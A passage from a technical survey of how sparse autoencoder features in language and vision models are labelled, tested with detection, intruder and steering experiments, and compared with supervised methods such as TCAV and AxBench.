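A label based only on the strongest activations tends to be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top excerpts led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the whole range of activation led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74. The narrow label would have looked accurate in a test that used only top excerpts.

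The labels in Andrylie and colleagues' study show the same tendency. GPT-4.1 wrote them from the 40 strongest examples of each feature. Their precision averaged 0.85 and their recall 0.64, which means that most texts matching a label did activate the feature, but the labels missed more than a third of the activating texts.

Sampling from the whole range can also produce a poor label. For another feature, the top excerpts led to a label about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. Given a random sample of activations, the model missed the pattern and wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. On average, sampling across the range does slightly better, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 against 0.73 for top examples. When an individual feature matters, it makes sense to write a label each way and compare them.

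### Easy negatives and broad labels

The opposite error, a label that is too broad, is harder to catch, because the negatives in the standard test are random. Suppose that someone proposes the label "water" for feature 412. It covers the sprinklers as well as the rain, so the judge accepts more of the activating excerpts. Few random excerpts mention water, so there are few false alarms. The picture changes if the negatives are hard ones about rivers, taps and swimming pools (all numbers invented):

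| Label | Activating texts accepted | Random negatives accepted | Accuracy | Hard negatives accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 80 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.88 | 10 of 100 | 0.85 |
| water | 95 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 0.945 | 90 of 100 | 0.525 |

The label "water" scores best on the standard test, though it is nearly useless for predicting which texts about water activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random texts rarely contain the word that activates the feature. The test therefore cannot show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in some contexts. A test with random negatives would miss cases like the factory sense of "plant" in the ConceptViz search.

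*SAEExplainer* gives a real example of a broad label. Neuronpedia labeled feature 1943 as instructions for web development, but texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature. The feature responds to Dart, a programming language. Neuronpedia's label might well have passed a detection test, since Dart code looks like web development and few random texts do.

Balanced test sets also overstate a label's precision when the feature is rare. If feature 412 is active in one excerpt out of 1,000, then 100,000 random excerpts contain 100 that activate it. At the rates above, the label "rain" matches 80 of them, but it also matches 4% of the other 99,900, or about 4,000 false positives. Precision falls from 0.95 to 0.02. So a label can have a good detection score even when most of the ordinary text it matches does not activate the feature.

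*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that broad explanations can score well even when they are inaccurate, and that automated scores rarely show significant differences between SAE designs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with either the feature directions or the activation patterns fixed at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high score therefore shows that a language model can predict when a feature is active, but is weak evidence that the SAE has found a direction that the model being studied uses.

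### One feature, several datasets

A label can also depend on the dataset its examples come from. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) described this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an earlier language model from Google. The sentences from one dataset that most activated a neuron often seemed to share a simple concept, but with sentences from another dataset, the same neuron seemed to represent something else. They attributed this partly to the geometry of the model's activations and partly to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets.

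The strongest activating examples for feature 412 might be about floods in news articles and about sprinklers in a gardening forum. A label written from either set would score well on texts from the same source. OpenAI similarly warned that its neuron explanations describe a correlation and could do very poorly on a different kind of text.

The choice of dataset also determines which features get a label. When Paulo and colleagues replaced their web text with the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, the share of features that were never active fell from 15% to 1%. The median detection score hardly changed, at 0.76 with the Pile and 0.74 with the web text. This does not rule out the illusion, since different labels can get similar scores.

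### Closer negatives, and scores without labels

One fix is to use harder negatives. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for sentences that are similar to the activating ones but do not activate the feature. These close negatives are better at showing that a label is wrong, and Ma and colleagues report that using them exposes biases in existing labelling methods. For example, a sentence about a river that does not activate feature 412 would be evidence against the label "water".

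Ma and colleagues also replace the single description with a structured format of several components, which suits polysemantic features better, and refine the explanation step by step in a tree of candidates. Both changes improved the explanations. The idea of revising a label after a failed test goes back to OpenAI's work on neurons, and more recent systems use AI agents to run the whole cycle of testing and revision.

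EleutherAI's other fix doesn't use labels. A poor label score can mean either that the feature is incoherent or that the label is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate the two with an *intruder* test. A judge sees four excerpts that activate the feature, all from the same decile, and a fifth that activates only other features. The judge has to pick out the fifth, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. If the feature follows a recognisable pattern, the judge should be able to do better than that, even if the pattern is hard to put into words.

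Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the excerpts came from the highest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features correlated with the human scores at 0.85, so a language model can probably replace people on this task. They also tried a version that needs less compute because it compares text embeddings, but its correlation with human scores was only 0.48.

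In a variant of the test, all five excerpts activate the feature, and the intruder differs only in how strongly it does so. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time. For many features, then, the strongest examples differ visibly from the rest, which we wouldn't expect if features were simple on-off detectors for a single concept. This is a good reason not to label a feature from its strongest examples alone.

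The intruder test shows that a feature has a pattern but does not provide a label for it, so linking the feature to a concept still requires writing a label and testing it. The intruders are also easy negatives, so a judge who sees four texts about rain and one about violins can find the odd one out without knowing whether the feature represents rain, water or weather.

### Labels for image features

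With images, the labeller has to work out which of the many things in a picture activates the feature. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested ways of doing this on synthetic faces, microscope images of tissue, and satellite images. They showed GPT-4.1 images that activate a feature, usually with some that do not, and asked it for a label. They then adapted the detection score by having GPT-4.1 use the label to classify new images and calculating the F1 of its answers. Guessing gives an F1 of about 50%.

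More images helped in all three datasets. For faces, F1 rose from 48.2% with one example to 60.9% with 24. As with text, the most extreme examples were a poor basis for labels, at least for tissue and satellite images. For example, a feature for pale staining in tissue may be most active on an empty slide, which is pale but does not help anyone recognise the concept.

Negative examples in the prompt should help the labeller rule out things that merely accompany the concept. Andrylie and colleagues' results suggest what can happen without them. GPT-4.1 saw only activating examples, and for one feature specific to English it wrote a label about conversational fragments, filler words and idioms, with no mention of English. The language is easy to overlook when every example is in English.

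The ideal negative would be the same image without the concept. Meissen and colleagues generated such *counterfactual* pairs. They took the vector that represents an image, pushed it up and down along the feature's direction, and had a diffusion model turn both results into pictures, such as one face with glasses and one without. They compared these pairs with real images chosen in other ways (F1 in %, with GPT-4.1 as the labeller):

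| Negatives in the prompt | Faces | Tissue | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random images | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

The counterfactuals helped with faces, where many concepts, such as glasses or a hat, are local and removable. For tissue and satellite images, they did worse than using no negatives. Meissen and colleagues explain that concepts such as "open water" fill the whole image, so removing one means replacing everything, and it isn't clear what the counterfactual should show.

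Even for faces, counterfactuals did not always help. When the open model Qwen3-VL wrote the labels, they scored 64.7% with counterfactuals and 66.9% with random negatives. Counterfactuals did better with GPT-4.1 on face attributes that were known in advance, where the labels scored 87.5%, against 85.2% with random negatives. The true names of the attributes scored 88.2%, which supports the score as a measure of label quality, since a correct label should do well on it.

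Real images that closely resembled the positives made worse negatives than random ones in all three datasets. Meissen and colleagues suspect that real images differing only in the target concept are rare, so a close neighbour usually differs in other ways too and misleads the labeller. This result concerns negatives used to write labels, so it does not contradict Ma and colleagues' case for close negatives, which they used to test labels.

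Scores for image features, like those for text, need to be checked against human judgments. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested a score based on image captions in a user study, which confirmed that the score captures how good people find an explanation. The standard interpretability metrics for image SAEs did not correlate with that score or with one another, so how interpretable a feature appears may depend on the metric used.

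*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) splits the labelling between two models. It first masks each image except for the patches where the feature is active and a narrow margin around them. A vision-language model then describes what remains visible in each image, and a text model summarises the descriptions. At layer 5 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this produced a valid summary for 98.8% of features, against 66.4% when a single model summarised all the images at once. These rates measure how often a summary was produced and are little evidence that the summaries were correct.

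Liao and colleagues' way of choosing images may also make features look cleaner than they are. They rank images by the feature's mean activation multiplied by how well the active patches match a single coherent region. In one of their examples, the feature closely matches a region of rice but is more active on an image of a shelf with a similar colour. The ranking favours the rice, and they treat the shelf as noise. But the shelf is evidence that the feature responds at least partly to colour, and a labeller who never sees it will probably write "rice".

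## Steering tests and descriptions of output effects

Researchers usually use steering to check what a feature does to the model's output, because a label written from activating texts describes only when the feature is active. Bricken and colleagues tested features this way on a small model in 2023, and a study of a commercial model made the method widely known a year later.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

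In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They used the residual stream in the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, including eleven for San Francisco, while an SAE with 1 million features had only one for the city.

The best-known feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The team recognised it from the inputs that activate it. According to Anthropic's summary, these include discussions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Features of this kind also respond to images of what they represent.

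Templeton and colleagues measured how specific a feature is by grading the texts that activate it from 0 to 3. A text gets a 3 if the feature cleanly identifies the highlighted words, a 2 if the concept is loosely related to those words or appears close to them, a 1 if the connection is vague or lies further away in the text, and a 0 if there is no connection. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest activations. Most of the time that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

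Fixing the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded activation made Claude describe itself as the bridge, and the public could briefly talk to a version called Golden Gate Claude. Steering with a feature for transit infrastructure had a subtler effect. When asked for a brief answer on how to get to a grocery store down the street, Claude normally recommended walking, but with this feature at five times its maximum, it recommended walking across the bridge.

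These examples show that the directions influence what Claude writes about. But the steering strengths are far above any activation the features reach on normal text, so the examples are weaker evidence about what the features do in ordinary use.

### Clamping, adding and the reconstruction error

*Clamping* sets a feature to a chosen value, whatever its activation was before. The basic form of steering instead adds the same amount of a direction on every token. For example, the invented feature 412 has an activation of 0 on "violin" and 3.1 on "drizzle". Adding five times its decoder direction raises its strength to 5 on "violin" and 8.1 on "drizzle". Clamping it to 5 makes it equally strong on both, by adding 5 on "violin" but only 1.9 on "drizzle". Clamping it to zero removes the feature where it is active and changes nothing elsewhere, so it is a good test of whether an output depends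 on the feature.

Clamping edits the SAE's code, and putting only the new reconstruction back into the model would discard the reconstruction error $e$, which changes the activations even without an edit. Researchers therefore add $e$ back. If the columns of $D$ are the decoder directions and $z'$ is the edited code, the result is

$$x' = b + Dz' + e = x + D(z' - z)$$

Clamping a single feature to a value $c$ gives $x' = x + (c - z_f)d_f$. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) set $c = 0$, which subtracts $z_f d_f$ and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Any later change in the model's computation is then due to removing that feature's contribution.

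### What reproduced on Llama 3.1

Outside researchers have no access to Claude's activations, so *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using public SAEs for all 32 layers.

Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results. Feature 9463 in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, although it missed some specialist terms such as "ristretto". They wrote sentences for each of the four grades of relatedness, and the feature's activation rose from each grade to the next. Turning the feature up changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. When they turned it down, the model no longer named coffee as the part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil, and instead described a product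 that was "100% natural".

Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. The right strength also varied from feature to feature. A coefficient of 2 was enough for the coffee feature, while Ronge and colleagues used 10 for a feature about sadness and 15 for one about phrases like "would have". They describe the coefficient as a multiple of the feature's existing contribution, so these numbers are not comparable with Templeton and colleagues' multiples of a feature's maximum.

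Small changes in steering strength can have unpredictable effects. In a test of a tennis feature, the unsteered model named baseball as its favourite sport. With a coefficient of 1, it named soccer instead and also mentioned basketball, but never tennis. With a coefficient of 2, it wrote about tennis and famous players, then moved on to other sports.

An Anthropic follow-up study found a "sweet spot" of steering coefficients, between −5 and 5, that did little harm to the model's performance on a general knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues point out that steering a feature with no effect would also leave performance intact.

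In some cases steering exposed a wrong label. Feature 30028 in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee", but it is active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the team suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Steering with another feature, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also suppressed the word "exposure" in a sentence about photography. Prompts about only drinks or dangerous chemicals would probably not have revealed either error, so choosing prompts matters as much for steering as choosing negative examples does for testing labels.

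Labels were also a poor guide to which feature to steer. More than 150 features across the 32 layers had labels that mentioned coffee. Three had the same label, "references to coffee", but differed in when they were active and how they changed the output. Another was labelled as being about drinks, particularly wine and coffee. It was active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" by itself.

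Ronge and colleagues chose these cases by hand and do not claim that they are representative. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on steering for safety, but the cases can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

### Labels from the output side

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured this on thousands of features. They argue that a complete description covers both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. For example, one feature activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes the concept of war. Together, these two facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

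They propose two ways to write a label from the output side. *VocabProj* builds on the vocabulary projection but first applies the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector as the model itself does before computing logits:

$$w = W_U \, \text{LayerNorm}(d_f)$$

GPT-4o mini then writes a label based on the 50 tokens with the highest values in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest. Since these tokens can include noise, the prompt includes an instruction to look for a theme that the relevant ones share.

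*TokenChange* measures a feature's effect on the output by running the model, so unlike a projection, it includes the effect of later layers. It takes 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, records the logits at every position, clamps the feature to a high value and records the logits again. It then gives GPT-4o mini the 20 tokens whose logits rise most on average and the 20 whose logits fall most.

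Both methods take little computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the neurons in Gemma 2 2B's feed-forward (MLP) layers, collecting activating texts takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and about 390 times as much as TokenChange, even with a fairly small sample of text.

The labels were compared using two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's highest activation in each sentence is greater, on average, for the first group than for the second.

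In the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature clamped to two positive and two negative values. The team chose these values to shift the next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, so that features with naturally large and small effects can be compared fairly. They did the same for two random features. GPT-4o mini then reads the label and the three sets of texts and picks the set that belongs to the label, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

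Here are the pass rates, in per cent, for SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The 95% margins of error are two to three percentage points.

| Source of the label | Llama, input | Llama, output | GPT-2, input | GPT-2, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
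| One label from all the raw data | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| The three labels joined together | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

In both settings, about half or more of the labels written from activating texts failed the output test. Some of those failures are probably due to the features themselves or to noise, since no method did very well. The highest scores, about 66%, were for residual-stream SAEs.

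Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that labels from activating texts score best on the input test and output-side labels score best on the output test, often by a wide margin. The table supports the first claim more clearly than the second. For GPT-2's residual stream, the three single methods scored almost the same on the output test.

The evidence for combining the input and output sides is stronger. In Gemma 2, the combined labels beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. Writing one label from the raw data generally did better on the input test, and joining the separate labels did better on the output test. The team suggests that a longer, more detailed description is more likely to produce at least one test sentence with a word that activates the feature, while a shorter one is easier to match to steered text.

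Like detection with random negatives, these tests are easy for broad labels to pass. The instructions for the input test specify negative sentences that are completely unrelated to the label, and the output test compares the feature with two random features.

The team sampled 100 features whose labels passed both tests and manually compared each feature's label from activating texts with its VocabProj label. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the other, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear connection.

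Output-side labels can also help with features that seem never to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as "dead" and wrote test prompts from their VocabProj and TokenChange results. These prompts activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features and 9% of the dead MLP features. For example, one feature's projection suggested video games, a prompt about player agency and branching narratives activated it, and steering it produced texts about games. However, each feature was tested on about 1,600 prompts, most of them short strings of tokens, and a comparison with random tokens would show how much the output-side information helped.

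Both methods describe features through vocabulary tokens, so they work poorly for features that are hard to put into words, such as one that tracks a token's position.

### Choosing features that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that choosing a feature because it is active on a concept often gives the wrong feature for changing the model's behaviour. They take the tokens that a feature's vocabulary projection ranks highest and compute two scores. The *input score* measures how well these tokens match the ones on which the feature is active, and the *output score* measures how well they match the feature's effect on what the model generates.

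Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, give a formula for the output score. For a set $M$ of representative tokens from the projection, it is

$$P(M) = \left(1 - \frac{\min_{i \in M} \text{rank}(i)}{|V|}\right) \max_{i \in M} p(i), \qquad S_{out} = P_{int}(M) - P_{base}(M)$$

Here $p(i)$ is the probability of token $i$ as the next token, $\text{rank}(i)$ is its place in the model's ranking and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. $P_{base}$ comes from the normal run and $P_{int}$ from a run with the feature amplified. Suppose the most likely rain word normally has rank 25,600 out of 256,000 and a probability of 0.00001. Then $P_{base} = 0.9 \times 0.00001$, or almost zero. If amplifying feature 412 moves the word to first place with a probability of 0.4, the output score is about 0.4, so a single token from the set is enough for a high score.

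Arad and colleagues report that few features have both high input scores and high output scores. Features with high input scores were relatively ineffective for steering, even when they looked relevant to the concept. Removing features with low output scores improved steering by a factor of two to three and made it competitive with supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples. The output score is itself a small steering test, so it should predict steering better than activations do, and it is useful for screening many features with little compute. The experiments in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* cover only residual-stream features in Gemma 2 models, steered one at a time.

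*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, the features whose activations correlated best with a behaviour were not the best choice for steering. Features close to the direction that a trained classifier uses to detect the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. Steering a concept that has split into several features may therefore require several of them.

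Wang and colleagues tested whether more interpretable SAEs also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with a form of detection score and steering with AxBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge gives each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept gets zero.

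Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings of SAEs using Kendall's $\tau$. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The result was 0.298, which means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with hundreds of active features per token.

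They then selected features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its next token. With their default setting, this confidence measure is the negative log probability of the likeliest token:

$$C = -\log \max_i p(i), \qquad \Delta C = C_{int} - C_{base}$$

Features with a large change in either direction are candidates for steering. Unlike the output score, this measure ignores which token the feature promotes, so it can only indicate that the feature has a strong effect. The average steering scores, out of a possible 2, were:

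| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The advantage also reversed for one SAE design in Gemma 2 9B, where the output score did far better, at 0.389 against 0.143. All of these scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2, so even the selected features often failed at least one of the three criteria.

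With the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell almost to zero ($\tau$ = 0.08, 95% interval −0.06 to 0.22). In their 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues had compared interpretability with the percentage gain from selection and got −0.07. These results show that a good average label score is little help in choosing an SAE for steering. Because they compare whole SAEs, they do not show that a clearly interpretable feature steers worse than an obscure one.

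### Reading a feature's role from its weights

Liu and Deng suggest a reason why some features have no clear effect on the output. Their method requires no text. They find which tokens activate a feature by comparing its encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, with the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. They find which tokens the feature promotes by projecting its decoder vector onto the output vocabulary, as VocabProj does.

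They call a feature *semantic* if its top ten tokens in one of these projections are similar in both spelling and meaning, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. This definition is narrow. A rain feature that promotes "wet" and "umbrella" might fail it because the words are spelled so differently.

By this definition, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B were semantic on the output side. The share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last. On the input side, Llama had many semantic features in the early layers and hardly any after the first third of the model. Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, which explains why its input and output results look alike. The percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set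 by inspection, but the patterns across layers were fairly stable when they varied the thresholds.

In Llama, an output-side label for an early feature may therefore have little to describe, while a label based on texts that activate the feature could be accurate. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that VocabProj did worse on the output test in early layers.

Liu and Deng checked the output projections by clamping features to zero on the texts that activated them most. Removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For other features of similar size that were active at the same position, the change was 0.02 to 0.13.

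Other features mainly affect attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. A feature can change which earlier tokens a position draws on, or how much later tokens draw on that position. Liu and Deng identified such features from the weights of the next layer's attention heads. In every test, removing one of these features changed the relevant attention values by a median of at least 9 times as much as removing a comparable feature. Such a feature may not promote any recognisable group of words, so a weak result in a word-based steering test does not mean that the feature has no function.

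### Asking a vision model what it sees

Steering can also produce labels for image features. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, worked with Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, in which a vision encoder turns an image into vectors that a language model takes as input. They gave the model a plain white image, added a feature's decoder direction at every position in the encoder, and prompted the language model to describe the image. Since the image was blank, the description should depend mostly on the feature. Random directions of the same length gave much worse labels, so the prompt alone does not explain the results.

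For comparison, the same language model wrote labels from the five images that activated each feature most, with heatmaps showing where the feature was active. An image generator then made pictures from each label, and the label's score was the AUROC, which measured how well the feature's activation separated these pictures from random photographs. Labels from steering scored 0.675 for Gemma 3 and 0.655 for InternVL3, while labels from top images scored 0.791 and 0.775.

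Labels from steering did have the advantage that they could avoid naming a conspicuous object that merely accompanies the concept in a feature's top images. For one feature, the top images led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of thin, intertwined branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods' labels differed most in how well they matched the active part of the image. In more than 40% of these cases, the label from top images with heatmaps described an animal, while the label from steering correctly described the background. This figure doesn't apply to features in general, because the team picked the cases where the methods disagreed most. Hiding the inactive parts of the images cut it to 6–8%, so much of this error can be avoided without steering.

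The labels were best when the team combined the two methods, adding the feature's direction while the model looked at the top images. The AUROC rose to 0.838 for Gemma 3 and 0.833 for InternVL3. However, with heatmaps, almost 39% of the labels in the 300 difficult cases still named an animal instead of the background.

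## Matching features to labelled data

In most of the pipelines so far, a language model writes the label. If people have already marked a concept in a set of texts or images, researchers can instead calculate which feature agrees best with the marks. They can also use the marked examples to build a direction for the concept without searching a dictionary of features. In several comparisons, this simpler approach has done better than SAEs.

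### Overlap with image regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched single units of image classifiers to visual concepts. They merged several image collections into one dataset, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For most kinds of concept, the labels mark which pixels belong to the concept.

The units come from convolutional networks, where each unit produces a map of activations across the image. For each unit $k$, the method sets a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges the map to the size of the image and marks the area above the threshold, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$. It then compares this mask with the area $L_c(x)$ that people marked for concept $c$, using *intersection over union*:

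$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose that a unit's mask covers 300 pixels, the lamps in the images cover 400, and the two areas share 100. The union is 300 + 400 − 100 = 600 pixels, so the IoU is 100/600 ≈ 0.17. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its IoU with some concept is above 0.04, and label it with the concept that has the highest IoU. This cut-off is low, since two areas of equal size pass if they share 8% of their pixels. But some very common concepts cannot reach it, because a unit's mask covers only about 0.5% of the pixels in the dataset. If a colour fills more than an eighth of all pixels, its IoU with the mask stays below 0.04 however well the unit tracks it.

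Bau and colleagues asked people whether the labels described the image patches that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of one network, people accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human-written labels but only 37% of the others, because Broden had too few simple colours and textures to describe what those units respond to.

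They also tested whether the matches were specific to the original units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of a layer, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer contains the same information, but 80% fewer concepts had a matching unit. This is good evidence that the original units match concepts more often than random directions in the layer do.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more sceptical, because even in the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units pass the 4% threshold and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Overlap also does not show that the network uses the unit for the concept. Showing that would require removing the unit and checking whether the network gets worse at tasks that involve the concept.

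### Building a direction from examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that starts from a concept and measures its influence on the network's output. To study stripes, a user collects perhaps 30 photos of striped things and a set of random photos, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets using the network's activations at one layer. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary, $v_C$, is the direction for the concept.

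The next question is whether moving the activations in this direction would make the network more confident that a photo shows, say, a zebra. If $f(x)$ is the activation vector for image $x$ and $h_k$ computes the logit for class $k$ from it, the sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, $X_k$, for which this is positive:

$$TCAV_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

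If the stripes direction raises the zebra logit for 90 of 100 zebra photos, the score is 0.9. The score doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept with a tiny positive influence on every photo would score 1.

A classifier will produce a direction for any set of images, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photos as counterexamples. They accept the concept only if a t-test shows that the mean score differs from 0.5. With that many runs, a small departure from 0.5 can be statistically significant, so the score itself is also worth checking.

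The direction can also pick up things that accompany the concept in the examples. Kim and colleagues built a direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to rank photos of stripes. The top three photos showed pinstripes, probably because the CEO pictures included suits and ties. A direction built from examples is only as specific as the contrast between the two sets, and easy negatives cause the same problem for labels.

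### AxBench: SAEs against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested whether SAE features are better than directions of this kind. It sampled 500 Neuronpedia labels for each of four Gemma Scope SAEs, two for Gemma 2 2B and two for Gemma 2 9B, and treated each label as a concept. GPT-4o-mini then responded to instructions with text that expressed the concept. Responses without the concept served as negatives. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples.

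The test examples included hard negatives based on words with several meanings. For the concept "rain", a hard negative might be a text about a bathroom shower, since "shower" can also mean a short rainfall.

In the *detection* task, each method scores how strongly a text expresses the concept, and AUROC measures how well the scores separate positives from negatives. In the *steering* task, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method tries to bring in the concept. The steering score is the one that Wang and colleagues used, the harmonic mean of an LLM judge's ratings for concept ($c$), instruction following ($i$) and fluency ($f$):

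$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

The simplest supervised method is *difference in means*, which subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. A *linear probe* is a trained classifier like the one in TCAV. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small additions to its weights. Wu and colleagues tested two versions of the SAE method, one using the feature whose label had supplied the concept and the other using the feature with the best AUROC on the training examples.

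| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature with the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer, and ReFT-r1 was the only steering direction that came close to fine-tuning. Difference in means also beat the SAE at both detection and steering, although both had low steering scores. The linear probe, another supervised direction, was excellent at detection but worse than the SAE at steering.

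The two SAE rows matter most for linking. Choosing the feature using labelled examples rather than by its label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. This suggests that the dictionary often contained a good detector for the concept, but under a different label. The better detector was no better at steering, which fits other evidence that what activates a feature can differ from what the feature does to the model's output. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, which makes the 0.917 less impressive and implies that most of these concepts must have been easy to recognise from vocabulary alone.

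Wu and colleagues accept that the labels partly explain the SAEs' poor results. Neuronpedia's labels often describe specific tokens and miss more abstract patterns. For the smaller model, the SAEs were also at a disadvantage because they were trained on the base version, while the tests used the version trained to follow instructions.

### Stack Exchange tags as labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs, and that SAEs can steer much better when researchers use labelled data to choose and name the features. Their data come from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports, where people tag their questions by topic. A question about Major League Baseball, for example, might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb". The pipeline treats each tag as a concept and every SAE feature as a possible detector for it.

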